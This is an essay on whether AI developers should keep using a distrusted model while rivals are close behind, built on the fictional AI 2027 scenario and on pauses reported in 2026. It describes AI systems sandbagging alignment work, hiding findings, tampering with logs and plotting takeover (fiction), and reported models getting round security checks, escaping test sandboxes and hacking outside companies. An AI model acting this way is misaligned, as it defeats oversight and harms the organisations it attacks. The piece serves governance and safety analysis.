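# Whether to keep using a distrusted AI system when rivals are close behind

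## The decision and the bodies that make it

Companies that build highly capable AI systems also use them to write code, run experiments and guard their networks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will work inside the companies that develop them before they work anywhere else. A system in that position may be misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, whether or not it hides them. Its overseers may be unable to prove this. A distrusted system is one whose overseers have evidence, but not proof, that it is misaligned or acts beyond what they authorised it to do.

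A developer that distrusts its AI system has to decide whether to keep using it. With no competition, the developer could stop and investigate for as long as it liked. The decision is harder when a rival is weeks or months behind, because the developer may lose its lead if it stops or lose control of the system if it continues.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction, contains the plainest published version of this decision. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month up to a meeting where ten people vote on whether to keep using its best model.

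### The vote on Agent-4

In the AI 2027 scenario, the distrusted system is Agent-4, which by September 2027 does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers from answers that merely looked honest. The scenario tells readers outright that Agent-4 is misaligned, but OpenBrain's staff have only signs of it.

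One sign comes from Agent-3, the older model that tests Agent-4. Adding random noise to a neural network should make it perform worse. But when Agent-3 adds noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks (research on making AI systems pursue the intended aims), though not at most other tasks. The obvious explanation is that Agent-4 was spending effort on doing those alignment tasks badly, and the noise disrupted that effort. Interpretability probes, which read a network's internal activity somewhat as an EEG reads a brain's, also keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has good reason to think about both during alignment research, but the probes also flag them during other work.

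Neither sign is conclusive. The probes raise false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every one of these flags is false. The alignment team has also built "model organisms", which are models made misaligned on purpose for study. These provide fairly clear evidence that the company's training would not remove deliberate misalignment and that its tests would not detect it, but they don't show whether Agent-4 is misaligned. Still, all of this evidence is consistent with Agent-4 being misaligned, and the most worried researchers put it in an internal memo.

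The safety team asks OpenBrain to suspend Agent-4 until the team has finished further tests. In the meantime, OpenBrain would go back to Agent-3 and have it design a new system that people can inspect and trust, even if it is less capable. Company leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is two months behind, so Agent-4 keeps running.

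In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House, already nervous, expands its existing contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes both government employees and company leadership. It also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after OpenBrain's employees protest.

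The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are going by in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets additional safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

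AI 2027 has two endings, which split at a committee vote. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Two members changing sides would account for the difference. The evidence is the same in both endings, and DeepCent is equally far behind. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears.

After the vote to continue, the compromise is reduced to quick fixes. OpenBrain edits the written rules for the model's behaviour and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is very good at judging what evidence would make the committee stop, and it makes sure none appears. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems use a peace treaty as cover for agreeing on a joint replacement for themselves, which kills almost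 everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 off either, at first. It locks the shared memory through which the copies had communicated, so that they have to write to each other in English, where weaker models can read along. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about Agent-4's past research. The copies can no longer agree on a story and contradict each other. It turns out that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the insides of AI models and had hidden the discovery, so as to use it on its successor. That is enough for the leadership, which shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models. (The break is less clean than it sounds. In a footnote Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the team enlists Agent-4's help in training the replacement, because unassisted humans can no longer keep up.)

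The replacement, Safer-1, speeds up AI research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. It slowly regains the lead because the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The better ending therefore depends on extra computing power that a real leader might not have. The humans who stay in control are a small committee of executives and officials. OpenBrain faces the decision again in April 2028, when some of the researchers beg for more time to check a new and vastly more capable model. DeepCent is close again, and OpenBrain goes ahead with the model.

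### The scenario as evidence

The scenario's writers have some standing as forecasters. Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted the first part of the scenario there along with the team's own biographies. These describe Daniel Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Scott Alexander as a blogger who rewrote the material to make it engaging. The team developed the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they ran tabletop exercises. Even so, they think the changes they place in 2027 could happen up to about five times slower or faster.

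Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the racing ending first, as the course of events that seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might keep control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better of the two choices, but they do not recommend the slowdown ending, which by their own account makes optimistic technical assumptions and contains many actions they reject. They instead recommend a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

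*AI 2027* shows how such a decision could go, but it isn't evidence that a real one would go that way. Agent-4 is guilty in both endings, so readers who know this will find the majority in the racing ending reckless, even though the committee didn't know it. *AI 2027* has no ending in which the red flags are false alarms and OpenBrain gives up its lead for nothing, and none in which OpenBrain continues and is right to. It may also be too optimistic about detection, because it treats it as very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4, in which case no committee would meet.

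AI Futures Project has since changed some of its assumptions in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this scenario, two American rivals trail OpenBrain by a single month, and Agent-4 makes plans against its own shutdown. After the memo leaks, the Department of Energy oversees a week of tests in which Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, examine each other. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs. The White House nevertheless concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy. Elara-3 may keep running under extreme controls while experts continue testing it. The order comes too late to keep Agent-4 under control, because it has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In the original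 slowdown ending, the committee's vote was enough to bring Agent-4 under control.

### Terms

The story includes most of the actions a real overseer could take, though it names them less precisely. A *strategic lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, usually given in months. OpenBrain's lead was two months on the day of the vote.

*Withdrawal* means ending all use of a system, usually by returning to an older, better understood model. *Restricted use* is continued use with fewer permissions, narrower tasks or closer monitoring, for example with Agent-4's shared memory locked. A *pause* is a temporary stop to training, testing or use, with conditions for resuming. A pause and a withdrawal can overlap, as when the safety team wanted OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3 until the tests were complete.

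The chief executive's compromise is harder to classify. It is nominally restricted use, because it includes closer monitoring, but it took no tasks or permissions away from Agent-4, so it had the same effect as continuing.

### Why internal use matters most

*Internal use* is a developer's use of its own model for research, coding or security, whether or not the public has access. Cancelling a release keeps a suspect model away from customers but does not change how the company uses it internally. In *AI 2027*, the company was already using Agent-4 internally when the public first heard of it through the leak.

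Two of Agent-4's jobs at OpenBrain made it dangerous. It did the research that would produce the next model, so a misaligned Agent-4 could pass on its own aims. It also handled the company's cybersecurity. Its copies watched the network for suspicious traffic and searched the defences for holes, which other copies then patched. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that a model in this position has little reason to break out of its datacentre, because the company will let it design its successor as long as it looks trustworthy. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since an escaped copy could act without human approval.

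Copies of Agent-3 monitored the guard, Agent-4, by reading all of its code. But Agent-4 was much smarter than Agent-3, and monitoring takes computing power. AI 2027 estimates that a developer that spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring can check about a tenth of Agent-4's processing, if the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4.

METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, objects in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that many developers' safety policies, and much past work by evaluators, including its own, focus on testing before public release. It compares this to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main risk is to the customer. The risk from an Agent-4 would begin long before it had any customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* finds that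 developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. It recommends that they disclose the capabilities of models in internal use, how the company uses them, the safety measures around them, and who governs them.

### Who can stop it

An oversight body is any group with the power to stop or restrict a system's use. Different kinds of oversight bodies vary a good deal in what they have authority over.

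| Body | What it can stop | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Training, internal use and release, at once | It bears the commercial loss of stopping |
| Board committee | Anything the leadership does, by instructing or replacing it | It knows mainly what the leadership reports |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing by itself; a step that the company has agreed to hold until the evaluator reports | The company controls its access to the model |
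| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it forbid | A law about products on the market may not cover internal use |
| Government customer | Its own purchases, and more if the contract gives it a say | It may want the capability as much as the company does |

In September 2027 of the story, the decision belongs to OpenBrain's leadership alone. The company's board is barely mentioned, and mostly in a comparison: OpenBrain's staff can follow their AI systems about as well as the board can follow OpenBrain. *AI Behind Closed Doors* would give more weight to a special board inside the company that oversees internal use. It also considers whether existing laws cover internal use at all.

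The Oversight Committee holds the final vote. The government was already OpenBrain's customer, and it got its seats on the committee by amending a contract, without a new law. In the chapters that Manuel reposted, OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them". But the same officials have reasons not to stop OpenBrain. The Department of Defense, on seeing the earlier Agent-2, regards its hacking ability as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. Neither group on the committee is disinterested, because stopping would mean that the executives lose their market position and the officials lose a weapon.

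### Four answers

A body that distrusts an AI system while a rival is close behind has four options. It can keep using the system, accepting the danger from it to keep the lead. It can withdraw the system and accept the danger from the rival. It can restrict the system's use, hoping the remaining uses are enough to stay ahead while people investigate. Or it can try to slow down jointly with the rival, which would remove much of the reason for continuing.

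People who run real laboratories now describe their position in similar terms, and some laboratories paused work on their models in 2026. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

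He was writing about the whole industry, but a single company has fewer options. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. By that account, the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a further-reaching proposal for an international deal with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

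In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, China, by then three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he nods.

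## What AI laboratories did with distrusted models in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, but never all of it and seldom for long. OpenAI interrupted testing, training or internal use several times after its models exceeded their permissions, and Anthropic did so as well. The companies made these decisions without an order from any regulator.

### The long-horizon model

In May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model could work unattended for very long periods, and OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened next.

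Earlier models had stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way past it. In one experiment, it was told to share the results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission, and the model made one. In another session, it tried to access solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing, and said openly to the user and in its reasoning that it was getting around the check.

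OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including one case in which the model had tried, for no good reason, to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access. It gave no exact dates, but the model had been back in use for several weeks when OpenAI disclosed all this on 20 July.

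thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who called the paused model "well loved" and said that taking it down sacrificed "internal acceleration".

This decision looks the most like the choice over Agent-4 of any made in 2026. The distrusted system was an internal model that researchers valued, and OpenAI chose to pause its use and then restrict it. But OpenAI's choice was much easier, because it had caught its model misbehaving, whereas OpenBrain had only seen signs of misbehavior, and because only a limited group had been using OpenAI's model.

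### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators established that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The models were taking internal tests of their hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. Agents (copies of a model working through a task on their own) got out of their isolated test environments, shared what they found with each other and attacked outside systems, largely in search of help with the test. Most of the activity came from Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part.

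OpenAI had missed two chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating through a channel it should not have had, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who would lead the response in July did not recognize the significance of this. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the holes it knew of and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were on the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and widened their access over the next two days. On 16 July Hugging Face publicly reported an attack. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual activity on its own network.

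In early July OpenAI stopped the tests and restarted them, but it treated the trouble as an infrastructure fault. Nobody with the power to keep the tests stopped was asking whether the models could be trusted, because the evidence that would have prompted them to ask had stayed with another team. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

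OpenAI went further after 19 July. It began stopping the test runs and paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, and staff then decided for each remaining job whether it could safely resume. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, the closest any of these cases came to a withdrawal. It had no customers for that model to lose, and its products stayed available throughout.

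The company also rewrote its rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that OpenBrain's worried researchers faced, but it applies only to single alerts about single activities, which is much less disruptive than applying it to a company's best model.

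### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, the company found that, as early as April, several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of three organisations. One model had tried to access money without permission. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations from 23 July and also paused higher-risk training. It disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

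That figure comes from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which also lists incidents at two more laboratories. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test by Irregular, an outside firm. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had let the model reach the internet. On 18 September Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test. Google made this public only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

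In these cases, as at OpenAI, the overseers learned what a model had done after it had finished, sometimes months later. If a body waits for evidence before it stops a system, the developer may already have replaced the model by the time the body decides.

### The August pause and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra, an upcoming model. The causes were the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that Astra could hack well-protected systems without human help, though OpenAI had not caught it doing anything wrong. That ability would put Astra at "Critical", a level in OpenAI's safety framework that no earlier model had reached. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading laboratory to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities. A White House official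 told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the results. The pause was already over, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first.

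Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

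Before the paused work could resume, OpenAI wanted stronger isolation of its test environments, wider monitoring, and better evidence that models behaved as intended throughout training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

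It was a difficult time for OpenAI to slow down. According to investor figures that Liu cites, its revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was more than $11.5 billion. Some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed and wanted the company to catch up.

The largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level but argued that it was safe enough to release. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

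OpenAI based part of its argument on a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. It gave its models the hardest hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a second test, an automatic reviewer refused an action and the model had to decide what to do next. Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

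These are good results on the behaviour that had caused the trouble, but OpenAI had aimed Astra's training specifically at that behaviour, and it also designed and marked the tests. A clean score shows that the repair worked on the known fault. It is weaker evidence about undiscovered faults, and OpenAI had learned from the long-horizon model that its standard tests could miss those.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a generational leap at the launch. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra (the safety document that accompanies a model), a model of this kind must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it at all. The check therefore comes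 before internal use, which is where the danger in the OpenBrain story begins.

### The September pause

The next incident came on 20 September, about three weeks after work restarted. An internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape, but the mechanism for automatically stopping the run failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which drew on the company's incident report.

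OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The public learned of this on 25 and 26 September, along with the news that OpenAI agents searching American government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report, noted that the pause came just hours after the company disclosed the agents' behaviour. TechSpot, relying on the incident report, linked the pause to the escape of 20 September. The escape is the more likely cause, because it happened in training and the government incidents did not, but the timing made the cause hard to identify from outside the company.

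OpenAI's condition for resuming was loose. It said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and no outside body had to agree. It also said it expected to have to pause again. President Trump, asked about AI fears that week, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. OpenBrain's leaders make much the same argument to their President.

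On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI held back a finished model as well. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Siasat Daily that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company's researchers had raised the concerns. The first Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model to date, had been out for 25 days. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers still got a new model.

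Jain said the company wanted the model to be safe in its own testing and in users' hands, but her explanation covers only the release, not internal use.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after the public learned of the pause, and disclosed this on 23 October. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the company cut its training environments off from the internet before restarting and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed.

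Using AI agents to test containment was efficient, and OpenAI's agents found real flaws. But it meant that a company that did not fully trust its models relied on models to decide when it was safe to continue. If the testing agents were misaligned in the same way as the agents being contained, they would have a reason to withhold some of what they found. Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 exploits this weakness when it guards OpenBrain's network.

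By November OpenAI had built a central stop system, Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, it can halt any research job within 35 seconds, not counting the time people take to decide to intervene. Every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, which is a written argument that the job is safe. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it is working again. At the time of the report this applied to frontier research, with the rest to follow within days. OpenAI can therefore stop a system much faster than in July, when agents were active for days before anyone noticed.

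### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that followed his call in September for the industry to slow down. In its largest slowdown, Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, another Associated Press report, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and was not reacting to any particular security problem. He called a delay of six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

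Anthropic is using the delay in pretraining its next model to improve protection of the model's weights against theft and to work on alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, states that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than a hundred others. Small-scale internal research continued. If the improvements are not good enough in January, Anthropic will wait longer.

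Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause seems to have more to do with misuse by customers than with the models' own aims. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes it as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. Anthropic had released updated versions of its two strongest lines, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

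The same essay includes a smaller measure that applies more directly to internal use. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During this time, staff can study the model and, if they find it safe for internal use, use it for security and safety research. Amodei presents the measure as a trial and wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

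This rule addresses the job that made Agent-4 most dangerous, designing its own successor. Two weeks may be too short, since AI 2027's researchers needed longer to get from suspicion to proof even in the slowdown ending. Tech Trenches objects to the exemption because Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities and safety research, and in practice the two overlap. But the rule has one advantage over the other measures of 2026, since it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious.

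Anthropic was not falling behind and could accept some delay. It had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in what Ortutay calls the largest initial public offering on record. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, had estimated a few weeks earlier that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. At that speed, a six-week delay was a larger concession than it would have been in 2025.

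### The decisions compared

| Decision | What raised concern | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-horizon model, disclosed 20 July | Unauthorised actions in internal use | Staff access to the model | Work on new tests and safeguards | Exact dates not public; limited access back several weeks before disclosure |
| OpenAI, from 19 July | Hugging Face attack | Hacking tests; Internal Model 1; research use of frontier models with code or internet tools | Customer products | Jobs returned one by one |
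| Anthropic, from 23 July | Break-ins at three organisations | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training | Review of past tests | July and August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning for models due for release; largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August |
| OpenAI, after 20 September | Escape from a training environment | Training of the most capable models | Tests of the company's defences | Until 1 October; disclosed 23 October |
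| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Persistence and unauthorised behaviour | Public release | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol | Open |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No particular incident | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new advanced models | Small-scale research | At least six weeks for pretraining |

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic affected tests, future models and a research model without customers, but never the companies' main business. Customers could keep using GPT-5.6 Sol even though it had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a defence for this, since the public version has safeguards that the test version lacked, and the company's later experiments found that the product's normal setup could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. None of these cases required a company to give up, indefinitely and on ambiguous evidence,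 the system its lead depended on.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can confirm the incidents better than they can confirm the pauses. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and reported it before OpenAI knew who was responsible. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, then investigated the agents' behaviour independently. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI let them return twice because the initial data was too limited.

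On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified this. The lack of verification matters because OpenAI's case for resuming work depends heavily on monitoring, and the company had resumed training its most capable models three weeks earlier.

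Hardly anyone outside the companies could have followed the pauses as they happened. OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August after it had ended, and the 1 October restart more than three weeks after the fact. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about Anthropic, saying that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see the day pretraining began. A rival or regulator that wanted to act on these pauses would have had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

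This leaves room for a suspicion Liu found among online commenters in August, that a laboratory could stop a training run that was going badly, call this a safety measure and be praised for restraint. Liu concedes that it is hard to tell from outside OpenAI whether a run was stopped for safety or because it was going badly.

The suspicion is not very convincing for the August pause. The attack was real and embarrassed the company, and OpenAI restarted the held run within weeks. Astra, the product of OpenAI's largest training run to that point, came out on 3 September, but the held run was for future versions of it, and the public cannot know how that run was going before it stopped. GPT-6.1 Astra is a more doubtful case. Jain's reason is believable because the long-horizon model had shown the same mixture of persistence and disobedience earlier in the year. But a merely disappointing successor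 might have been treated the same way, and the published explanation comes only from OpenAI.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors.

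The critic also charges that the delay was good advertising. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence because a large index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, forcing some funds to buy it. Anthropic had lost ground through caution before. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

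Outsiders may soon see more of what happens inside OpenAI. California sued the company in November, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and the case could bring internal records before a court. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, they will see training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. With that access, an evaluator could probably tell whether OpenAI had stopped a run for safety or because it had gone badly. But none of the four has the job of confirming when a pause begins or ends.

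## The case for continuing to use the system

No company in 2026 gave up the system its lead depended on. There are four arguments for continuing to use such a system: a rival's system may be worse, the leader may need its own best system for defence, the evidence against that system may be weak, and a developer that stops may lose the means to make the field safer. These arguments have to persuade an overseer who takes the danger seriously. Much of the public opposition to slowing down comes from people who don't, or who are arguing about something else.

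### The public opposition

On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump whether it should. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary and said that winning would help address the risks. The next day he called the fears "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. These remarks are little help to an overseer with real evidence against a system, because someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no hard decision to make.

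In June, the Trump administration also used export control law to ban two American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It was worried about misuse and did not suspect the models themselves, but it still put national security ahead of speed while China was competing.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown but not a company slowing down on its own. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes his post saying that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other laboratories to do the same. He also wrote that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (*Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, Hindustan Times). David Sacks, Trump's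 former AI adviser, suspected that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. But he also said he would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, and told the laboratories to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Trump's claim is about national security, while Zuckerberg's is about market position. If OpenAI withdraws a model and Anthropic takes first place, OpenAI loses customers but the United States keeps its lead over China. A company can therefore cite the national lead as a reason to keep using a distrusted model only if no other American company could hold that lead, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

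Zuckerberg also made a political argument in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will have access to it. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that it appeared days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, quote him calling the idea that AI's dangers justify an extreme concentration of power "inherently problematic". On this view, a leader that withdraws its system leaves more power with the remaining companies. This is a good reason to want several capable developers, but it doesn't justify any of them continuing to use a system it distrusts.

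### A worse rival

The argument from a worse rival runs as follows:

1. A rival will soon have a system as capable as the leader's.
2. That system is no more likely to be aligned, and its owners are less careful.
3. If the leader stops, the rival's system will be the most capable one in use.
4. So the world is safer if the leader continues.

The second premise is easier to defend when applied to the AI systems than to the companies that own them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, so a leading company has little reason to expect a rival's next model to behave better. But those break-ins also make it hard for any of the four companies to claim to be the careful one.

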